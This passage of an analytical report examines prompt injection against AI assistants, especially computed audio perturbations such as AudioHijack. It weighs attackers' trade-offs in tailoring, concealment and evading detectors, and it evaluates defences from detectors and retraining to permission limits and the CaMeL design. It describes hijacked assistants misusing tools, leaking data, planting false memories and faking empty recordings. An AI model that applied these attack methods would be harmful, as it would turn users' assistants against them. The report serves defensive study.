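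The 77% comes from Chen and colleagues' context-agnostic recordings on Voxtral Mini, and the lower rates come from their context-specific ones. These figures are bounds across several behaviours, so the behaviour with the 18% rate may not be the one whose context-agnostic rate was closest to 77%. For a single behaviour, the advantage of context-agnostic recordings could be as small as 12 percentage points, or 1,200 people, or as large as 82 points, or 8,200 people.

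The success rate also has to include only cases where the assistant does what the attacker wants. In Liu and Lao's tests, attacks changed the assistant's reply far more often than they produced the behaviour the attacker wanted.

The audio comparison puts the context-specific recordings at a disadvantage, because Chen and colleagues report their success only on requests they were not built for. Suppose that such a recording works 95% of the time on the request it was built for, which is an invented figure, and at a lower rate u on all others. If a share q of people make the expected request,

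average success = q × 0.95 + (1 − q) × u

With u at 65%, the average reaches 77% once 40% of people make the expected request. With u at 18%, it reaches that level only once 77% of people make the expected request. An attacker who can predict what most of the audience will ask therefore gains little from covering all the other requests. But few carriers draw such predictable requests, and covering more requests takes little effort because the attacker needs few sample requests.

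### The cost of not knowing the model

The attacker in the example doesn't know what anyone will ask, but knowing would at best raise the success rate from 77% to 100%, adding 2,300 hijacks. The attacker also reaches 90,000 people who use other models. If the attacker knew which model each person used and had an equally good recording for each model, the total would rise from 7,700 to 77,000, adding 69,300 hijacks.

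The same comparison works for any numbers. Let N be the number of people reached, v the share who use the vulnerable model and s the success rate on it. If the recording has no effect on other models,

gain from knowing the requests = at most N · v · (1 − s)

gain from knowing the models = N · (1 − v) · s

An attacker gains more from knowing which models people use than from knowing the task whenever the share of the audience using the vulnerable model is smaller than the attack's success rate. At a success rate of 77%, knowing the models helps more if fewer than 77% of the audience uses the vulnerable one.

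Transfer between models reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it. Chen and colleagues' recordings for Voxtral Mini still worked 45% of the time, on average, on the larger Voxtral Small. If everyone else in the example used a model as closely related as Voxtral Small, and the 45% average held, using a suitable recording for each model would still add 28,800 hijacks. These assumptions favour the attacker, because the group had selected recordings that already worked locally, and most people's assistants are less closely related.

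Knowing which model somebody uses doesn't give the attacker its weights. Chen told *IEEE Spectrum* that closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are much harder to attack because so little about their architecture is public. He added that these models often contain open components, such as audio encoders, and that his group is studying whether attackers could target them. Targeting a shared component may not be enough, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that an altered image usually failed on another model even when both models used the same image encoder.

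### Permissions, early planting and concealment

A third party who gets a victim to deliver the payload needs no account, password or stolen device. But the payload can use only the permissions the assistant already has. If the attacker in the example wants an email sent and 30% of the affected assistants can send one, successes fall from 7,700 to 2,310. They fall further if the assistants ask the user before acting, as Voxtral Mini often did.

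Tool calls are also fragile because they must be in the right format. When Chen and colleagues made Voxtral Mini's choice of next token more random, attack success fell faster for tool misuse than for other behaviours.

A payload that works with any request is more useful when the attacker plants it well in advance. Someone who sends a file to a colleague this morning may have a good idea of what the colleague will do with it, but someone who uploads a song for strangers to find next year does not. The delay also makes it harder to predict which model people will be using. If half of the vulnerable model's users switched to an unaffected model each year, the 7,700 hijacks in the example would fall to 3,850 after one year and 1,925 after two.

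Eugene Bagdasarian, who worked on the 2023 attack on PandaGPT, told *IEEE Spectrum* that in real use, compression and other processing could weaken the attack signals in a recording. It is uncertain how much this would weaken AudioHijack, because Chen and colleagues suspect that resampling and filtering don't effectively remove its echo pattern.

*The Devil is in the Context* judges a payload's visibility relative to a particular view of the content, so an instruction in an HTML comment is invisible on the displayed web page but readable in its source. A computed sound has no comparable view in which a person could read the payload. Bagdasarian pointed out that odd characters or suspicious sentences can reveal a text attack, whereas human hearing is too limited to reveal much about an audio attack.

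Older research supports him, although it concerns hidden spoken commands. Kingsley (2026), in *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?*, a personal newsletter, describes a 2018 study in which Xuejing Yuan and co-authors hid commands in songs. None of 204 listeners identified the commands, but this doesn't rule out that some heard something wrong with the songs.

An attack that works for every request is also harder to hide. Chen and colleagues explain that controlling the reply precisely and performing well across requests typically require larger changes to the sound. An attacker who needs only one request to work could, in principle, make a quieter change. The assistant's next actions can still expose a well-hidden payload.

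### Standing out and blending in

If a user asks for a summary of a meeting and the assistant starts downloading a file, both people and software can notice that the action has nothing to do with the request. Weng and colleagues describe a defence called ToolFilter, which works out from the user's request which tools the agent will need and blocks the rest. If the user asks for a payment, an attacker's instruction to send an email should fail. But a false service charge on an electricity bill gets through, because paying it uses the same tool as paying the genuine bill.

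Weng and colleagues built a benchmark of 320 cases, each with a payload written to fit its task. The attacks succeeded 28.8% of the time against an agent without their defence. The benchmark doesn't pair these payloads with generic ones, so we can't tell from this figure how much the tailoring helped.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison more directly in *On Task, Off Track*. In their example, a user asks for a public workshop announcement based on planning notes, with private contact details left out. With a generic payload in the notes, the attacker tells the model to abandon the announcement and print an unrelated word. With a tailored payload, the attacker asks for the same announcement but with the wrong starting time or the organiser's private phone number. They tested seven models on tasks from ten language datasets and two agent benchmarks. They gave each attack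 method three attempts per task and counted a success if at least one worked.

Tailored attacks succeeded more often than fixed-goal attacks on every model. On the language tasks, their success rate was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher when they aimed for an incorrect answer and 1.7 to 17.3 points higher when they aimed for a harmful one. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, fixed-goal attacks succeeded on 3.2% of tasks, while tailored attacks succeeded on 36.7% when aiming for incorrect answers and 18.4% when aiming for harmful ones. At those rates, a fixed-goal attack would have to reach nearly six times as many people as a tailored harmful one to succeed the same number of times.

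The program that wrote the tailored attacks received the user's request, the relevant material and an acceptable answer, which a third party would rarely have. Such an attacker may also get only one attempt. If at least one of three attempts succeeded on 36.7% of tasks, the average success rate for a single attempt must be between 12.2% (a third of 36.7%) and 36.7%. The goals also differ. A wrong starting time is easier to slip into an announcement than a bank transfer, but it is less useful to most attackers. The smaller gains for harmful answers are therefore the better guide to what an attacker gains by knowing the task.

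Reaching more people also makes discovery more likely. If each victim independently has a probability r of noticing the attack and reporting the file, the chance that at least one of n victims does so is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If an attack has 7,700 victims and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting it, at least one report is almost certain (99.95%). If the payload blends in so well that only one victim in 100,000 would report it, the chance of any report falls to about 7%. A report can't undo the earlier hijacks, but it may lead a website to remove the file.

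However, a context-agnostic payload doesn't always stand out. A refusal, or a claim that the recording is empty, fits almost any request and looks like an ordinary fault. When Chen and colleagues had models check their own replies for signs of injection, the models almost never caught these behaviours but did better with openly malicious ones. Attackers therefore face a trade-off, because behaviours that blend in with every request tend to do less damage than a phishing link or a stolen calendar.

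### Laboratory demonstrations and documented use

Chen and colleagues' paper, its press coverage and the studies of altered images discussed earlier contain no confirmed case of a computed perturbation hijacking the assistant of someone outside a research project. The entry in the OECD's monitor that treats AudioHijack as a harmful incident names no victim.

The lack of a known case is weaker evidence of safety for perturbations than it would be for hidden text. A victim who found an unwanted email in the outbox would have little reason to suspect a podcast, and might hear nothing unusual if they played it again. A few small attacks could therefore have gone unrecognised. Based on the discovery formula, a campaign with thousands of victims would be more likely to be discovered.

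Hidden sound has a documented commercial use. Kingsley reports that in March 2016 staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, warned 12 app developers about code from SilverPush, a company whose software could use a phone's microphone to pick up inaudible signals in television sound and record what people were watching. A year later, Daniel Arp and co-authors found similar signals in four of 35 shops in two European cities, and identified 234 Android apps that listened for them. These signals carry an identifier to an app designed to receive it, and don't make a language model do anything. They are evidence that companies will use sounds that people can't hear, but not that anyone has attacked an assistant this way.

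Kingsley's account fits the stronger evidence, though it is not a systematic survey. The payloads found in résumés, research papers, web pages and court filings consist of readable language. The expected-success formula suggests this is because a sentence is easy to write, requires no access to weights and isn't restricted to one model. If all 100,000 people in the example used assistants that could read the sentence, it would need to work 7.7% of the time to match the recording's 7,700 hijacks. Only the most compliant models in Khodayari and colleagues' tests of web pages reached that rate.

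This comparison depends heavily on the 10% share. If half the audience used products built on the same open audio model, the recording would hijack 38,500 assistants, and a hidden sentence would need a success rate of 38.5% to match it.

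## Which defences work, and how well

A defender can try to stop a malicious recording from affecting the assistant's next action by adding a warning to the prompt, screening the recording, checking the reply, inspecting the model's internal activity, retraining the model or restricting what the surrounding software will do. Only the software restrictions can work regardless of the payload, because they don't depend on a model or detector recognising it. However, they do little to stop an attack from changing what the assistant says, and they make the assistant less useful.

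The figures for any defence depend on how hard the attacker tries. In a static test, researchers try existing attacks on a protected model. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to get past it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns that defensive prompts and fine-tuning are still vulnerable to adaptive attacks and offer no formal guarantee. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the results below come from static tests, so they show the most protection a defence is likely to give.

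### Warnings in the prompt

No defence existed for attacks like AudioHijack, so Chen and colleagues adapted several from work on text. The simplest was a prompt that explained the attack and gave two short examples. In one, the assistant correctly named a speaker's language. In the other, it agreed to delete all emails when asked for a transcript. The prompt then told the model to ignore any injected instructions.

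On Voxtral Mini, the warning lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for every behaviour except refusals and phishing links. The group had made the recordings for a model without the warning, so the warning would probably have even less effect against an attacker who prepared for it. To follow such a warning, the model must recognise an instruction and disregard it, but an AudioHijack recording contains no instruction.

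Defensive prompts are unreliable even when the payload is ordinary language. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, tested two such prompts on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, with instructions spoken in recordings or written in pictures and videos. In nine of the 12 comparisons, the model followed the injected instruction more often with the defensive prompt than without it. In the worst case, the larger model on videos, the rate rose from 19% to 39%. Hou and colleagues also found that system prompts had mixed effects against injected speech.

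### Screening the recording

A computed perturbation has to be precise, so a defender can look for one by distorting the recording slightly and checking how much the model's output changes. WaveGuard, a detector built for speech recognition, does this with four distortions: storing the sound with fewer possible values, resampling it, filtering it, and rebuilding it from a simplified description of the signal. Chen and colleagues adapted WaveGuard by comparing the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens before and after each distortion.

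Chen and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked recording as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Detection scored below 0.6 with all four distortions. They attribute the low scores to the durability of AudioHijack's echo pattern and to the instability of the probabilities as a signal for detection.

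Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model worked better. If x is the model's output with the whole recording and m(x) its output with some tokens masked, the detector's score is

KL(x ‖ m(x)) + KL(m(x) ‖ x)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. This method scored between 0.71 and 0.85, and masking fewer tokens gave better results. But at the alarm threshold where both error rates were equal, the detector still missed 21% to 36% of attacked recordings and flagged the same share of clean ones.

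A defender could instead try to destroy payloads without detecting them first. When Hong and colleagues added noise to recordings, the smaller Qwen model stopped following injected speech altogether, but its accuracy on questions about clean recordings fell from 61% to 35%. On videos, noise didn't reliably stop the attacks, and the larger model followed injected text more often with noise than without it.

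Text filters can also keep an agent from finishing its work. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document it flags, including any information the agent needs. In a test described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than a competing defence, but the agent finished only 16% of its users' tasks.

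### Checking the reply

A defender who can't find the payload in the recording may still notice its effect in the reply. Chen and colleagues gave the model the user's request and its own reply, and asked it whether the reply reflected injected instructions. This check caught 28% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of ordinary replies.

The check almost never caught refusals or claims to hear nothing, which look like ordinary faults. Its prompt included only the request and the reply, and neither shows whether the recording really was empty. A pirate accent or an unexpected link is easier to catch because it has no plausible connection with a request for a summary.

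If an attack makes a model falsely report that a meeting recording is silent, a second model from an unrelated family might expose the error by summarising the same recording. AudioHijack has not been shown to transfer between model families, so the second model would probably process the audio normally. However, every recording would have to be processed twice, and Chen and colleagues did not test this defence.

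### Inspecting the model's attention

An AudioHijack recording works partly by drawing the model's attention away from the user's request, and this leaves a trace. For each reply, Chen and colleagues recorded how much attention the new tokens paid to the recording and to the user context, in every layer of the network and in each of the attention heads that work in parallel there. They subtracted one set of weights from the other:

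D = W_recording − W_context

The group compressed D, a long list of numbers, with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the examples differ most. They then trained a simple classifier to separate attacked recordings from clean ones. It flagged 93% of the attacked recordings (a recall of 0.93), and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacked (a precision of 0.98).

The group then tested an attacker who knew about the detector and adapted to it. Recall fell to 0.69, so the detector missed 31% of attacks instead of 7%, and precision fell to 0.90. The attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. Suppose the original attack worked 90% of the time and the adapted one 80%, and detection doesn't depend on whether an attack works. The share of attacks that both succeed and escape detection would then rise from about 6% (0.90 × 0.07) to 25% (0.80 ×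 0.31).

Precision is also higher in a laboratory than it would be in a product, because nearly all recordings in a product are clean. The table applies the measured rates to 100,000 recordings, of which 100 contain an attack. The rows for attention assume that the laboratory test used equal numbers of clean and attacked recordings.

| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 100 | Clean recordings flagged, out of 99,900 |
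|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens, lowest error rate | 79 | about 21,000 |
| Model checks its own reply | 28 | about 4,000 |
| Attention patterns | 93 | about 1,900 |
| Attention patterns, adapted attack | 69 | about 7,700 |

Even with the best detector, about 20 of every 21 alarms would be false. A service could respond to an alarm by switching off tools for that conversation, which would inconvenience a user much less than rejecting the file. Running the detector would also require access to the model's internal activity, which a company that runs an open model has but a customer who uses a model through a paid service usually doesn't.

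### Training a model to ignore the injected part

Retraining can change how a model responds to a payload, so no separate detector is necessary. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues described a method called ERASE, which uses two copies of the same model. During training, the researchers know which part of each recording they injected. They replace that part with silence and give the result to the first copy, the teacher, whose weights stay fixed. The second copy, the student, receives the attacked recording and writes a reply. At every token of that reply, the software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible next token, and adjusts the student to bring them closer:

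minimise: average over tokens of KL( teacher with erased recording ‖ student with attacked recording )

The student therefore learns to answer as if the injected part were silent. Replacing that part with silence works better than using the original recording because it keeps the length and timing the same. Both methods stopped every attack in the audio test, but when transcribing ordinary speech, the student trained with the original recordings made errors in 22% of words, compared with 9% for the student trained with silence and 8% for the untrained model. After training, the user needs neither the teacher nor any information about where a payload might be.

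The table gives the results for injected speech on the smaller model, which has 3 billion parameters.

| Defence | Correct answers, clean recording | Correct answers, attacked recording | Replies that follow the injected speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 25.9% | 18.4% |
| Added noise | 34.5% | 33.7% | 0% |
| ARGUS | 59.4% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 57.1% | 54.0% | 0% |
| SecOPD | 59.4% | 58.5% | 0% |
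| ERASE | 61.2% | 60.1% | 0% |

ARGUS changes the model's internal state as it runs and filters its replies, while Meta-SecAlign, SecOPD and ERASE retrain the model. ARGUS blocked nearly every attack, but the model answered only a third of the users' questions correctly, evidently because the injected speech still affected it. Hong and colleagues measured this influence by removing the speech and calculating how much the model's probabilities changed. The score was 6.26 with no defence, 5.15 with ARGUS and 0.0095 with ERASE. Outside the test it was designed for, the audio version of ARGUS rejected 96% of the model's answers to a set of school mathematics problems that contained no attack.

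ERASE reduced the model's average accuracy on six other benchmarks by less than one percentage point. It worked similarly well on pictures and videos, and with the larger model, although SecOPD did slightly better on the larger model's audio test.

These results are strong, but the method assumes that the injection occupies one continuous region that can be separated from the useful content, such as a spoken sentence inserted into a recording or a block of text beside a picture. AudioHijack alters the meeting audio itself, so silencing the altered segment would also remove whatever people said in it. In the main experiment's 15-second recordings, nothing would be left. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they did not test adaptive attacks.

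The injected instructions in the test asked the model to output random strings, which no user would want, so a zero in the table doesn't mean that an attack disguised as part of the user's task would fail. Meta-SecAlign also has a zero, but in the experiments by Gong and colleagues described earlier, tailored text attacks succeeded on 36.7% of tasks against a larger model trained with that method.

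### Why more training attacks can give less protection

Developers often collect attacks that work, retrain the model on them and repeat the process. Help Net Security reports an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH which suggests that the number of attacks is a poor guide to how well this retraining works. One automated tool, PISmith, produced 7,132 working attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and another, RL-Hammer, produced 4,282 on the same model. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three new attacks.

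The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst result, an attack hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 of 40 (27.5%) for the other copy. Simple attacks had already beaten the original model on these tasks, so the rates are higher than they would be for ordinary tasks. Forty tasks is a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute it partly to repetition, because once a tool finds a trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reword that trick.

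PIPETTE sorts attacks by technique and rewards the attacking tool for finding new ones. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for agents. Attackers who kept rewriting their payloads for about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks. The training did not make the agent less useful, as Qwen3-4B completed 65% of tasks when not under attack, up from 62%.

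PIPETTE's check on actions could also help against a payload that isn't written in words, since it compares the action with the request rather than looking for suspicious text. But the model performs the check, so a perturbation that controls the model's output might also control the check's result. The experiment covered only text.

### What developers report

The largest developers now train their models against automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find successful attacks and uses to make its other models more robust. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the success rate of indirect injections in its internal tests fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of 18. OpenAI used GPT-Red for both this test and Astra's training, so the two are similar.

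Attacks from Gray Swan, an outside security company, were evidently harder for Astra to resist than OpenAI's own. Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. The chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at the same scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had succeeded independently 0.21% of the time, Astra's figure would have been about 3%.

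Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5's biggest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection across coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But "solved" is too strong, because Gray Swan's attacks on the same model still succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

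Gray Swan has since begun publishing its own comparison of models, which makes the field less dependent on what developers report about their own products. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open models were generally more vulnerable in this comparison. Their weights are also public, and an attacker needs a model's weights to compute a perturbation, so an organisation that chooses an open model may be exposed to both kinds of attack.

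Small differences between publications mean little. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% in OpenAI's system card but 20.0% in the figures that accompanied Claude Opus 5, although both tests allowed 15 attempts. The number of attempts matters much more. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against that model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate after 100 would be 99%. The actual rate is lower, which suggests that some scenarios resist nearly every attempt while others fail quickly. An attacker who hides a payload in a file may get only one attempt per victim, but can first test attacks on a personal account to find a scenario that fails quickly.

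How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. Safeguards helped more in an earlier browser test by Anthropic, which gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. In that test, they lowered the share of attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

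These figures are weak evidence about the attacks in recordings and images described earlier. OpenAI's account of its injection tests mentions neither audio nor computed perturbations. Its system card includes a test with images, but only of whether Astra responds safely when a user combines a picture with a forbidden request. Agents that use computers often work from screenshots, so Gray Swan's scenarios may well have included pictures of readable instructions. A low success rate for attacks of that kind would not show that a model can resist a picture with pixels computed to control it.

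### Limiting what the assistant can do

An assistant without an email tool can't send an email, whatever is hidden in a recording. Limiting permissions is therefore the simplest defence that holds against every payload, and it also works against attacks nobody has discovered yet. A developer can remove tools the product rarely needs, let the assistant read a calendar but not change it, or keep tools that read private data apart from tools that send data out. AudioHijack's two-step attack needed both a calendar tool and an email tool, so removing either would have stopped it.

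Blocking an assistant from sending email also stops it from sending the emails its user wants. Choosing tools separately for each request reduces this problem, but attackers can still exploit the tools a request needs. Weng and colleagues pointed out that ToolFilter can't block a false charge on a bill when the user has asked the agent to pay it.

Asking the user before a sensitive action preserves more of the assistant's abilities. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that lists when they must stop for approval, such as before some purchases and messages. It tested the policy on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy cut the share of runs with an unauthorised transaction from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data did not improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). These tests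 concerned an agent's mistakes more than deliberate attacks, so they don't show how well confirmation works against injection.

OpenAI gives this policy to the model as instructions, and a hijacked model may not follow them. Voxtral Mini often asked for confirmation on its own, yet the attacker still obtained the user's calendar in 59% of tests. Confirmation can stop every payload only if software outside the model blocks the action until the user approves it. The user also has to know what the approval covers. SafeBreach got past Google's check by making Gemini ask two questions at once, so that a "yes" to the harmless one counted as approval of the other. A safer prompt would come from the software, outside the conversation, and state the exact recipient or amount. People who have to approve every small action may stop reading the prompts, which is a reason to save confirmation for actions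 that are hard to undo.

### Keeping untrusted content away from decisions

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is a design that Debenedetti and co-authors published in 2025. It separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads outside content. Suppose a user types "Email Anna the decisions from this recording". The system would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the request but not the recording. It writes a short program that extracts the decisions, looks up Anna's address in the user's contacts and sends the email.
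2. A second model, which has no tools, processes the recording and returns a piece of text.
3. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before the email leaves, the interpreter checks the tool, the recipient, the text and their labels against a policy written in code, and allows or blocks the call.

Even if a payload in the recording takes full control of the second model, it can't add a step to the program. If it makes that model write a tool call, the interpreter treats the call as text, which ends up in the email to Anna. This protection doesn't depend on how the attacker built the payload, so it should work equally well against a computed sound and a hidden sentence.

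*CaMeLoT* (2026), a study that extends the design, explains that separating the two models is not enough by itself. An attacker may leave the plan alone and change the data that a legitimate step uses. For example, if the user asks the assistant to send the notes to "the address they mention in the meeting", the recording supplies the address. A policy can use the labels to block private notes from going to an address that came from an untrusted recording, or to require the user's approval.

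*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to systems of several agents and reports that it was much more secure than tool filtering or prompts that mark outside content as untrusted. In such a system, an agent that receives a malicious calendar title from another agent would treat it as data rather than instructions, a protection Gemini's orchestrator lacked when it opened the windows.

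The two papers describe the drop in completed tasks as small or "comparatively modest". It probably varies by task. The planning model can write a plan in advance for summarising a document and filing the result, but not for "Read this email and do whatever it asks", because the right actions depend on content it isn't allowed to read. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the drop will shrink as models become better at planning and writing code.

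CaMeL is also better at preventing harmful actions than harmful text. It should prevent tool misuse, one of the six behaviours that Chen and colleagues produced. The other five, including a false statement and a phishing link, are text that the second model could still return to the user. The software could remove links, but it cannot check whether a summary is true.

The planning model must receive the user's request without any untrusted content, and live speech also makes the two harder to separate. Separating them is easy when the user types the request and uploads a file, but a microphone picks up a spoken request together with any other sound in the room. The commands that Liu, Li and colleagues played near a user would therefore reach the planning model as part of the request.

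### Checking where a memory came from

The same kind of label could protect an assistant's memory. The software would record whether each saved note came from the user, a web page, a document or another person. It could refuse to save notes while the model is processing outside content, unless the user approves the exact wording. When it loads old notes into a new conversation, it could treat those from outside sources only as information and prevent them from starting tool calls.

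A rule of this kind would have stopped the web page that made ChatGPT save an instruction to leak later conversations. MINJA works by getting one user's false examples into another user's requests, which labels for each user could also prevent in an agent with a shared memory. However, users would have to approve facts they want the assistant to remember from their own documents, and the agent could no longer learn from everyone through a shared memory. CaMeL's results on AgentDojo don't measure any of this, so the benefit for memory is an inference from the design.

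A label is reliable only if the software knows where the text came from. A "Summarize with AI" button puts a company's words into the user's own message, so a simple check would label the resulting note as the user's. To prevent this, the software would have to treat any text that a link fills in as outside content, even after the user presses send. If someone later discovers that a website was planting notes, correct labels also let the provider find and delete every note from that site, even when users have forgotten visiting it.
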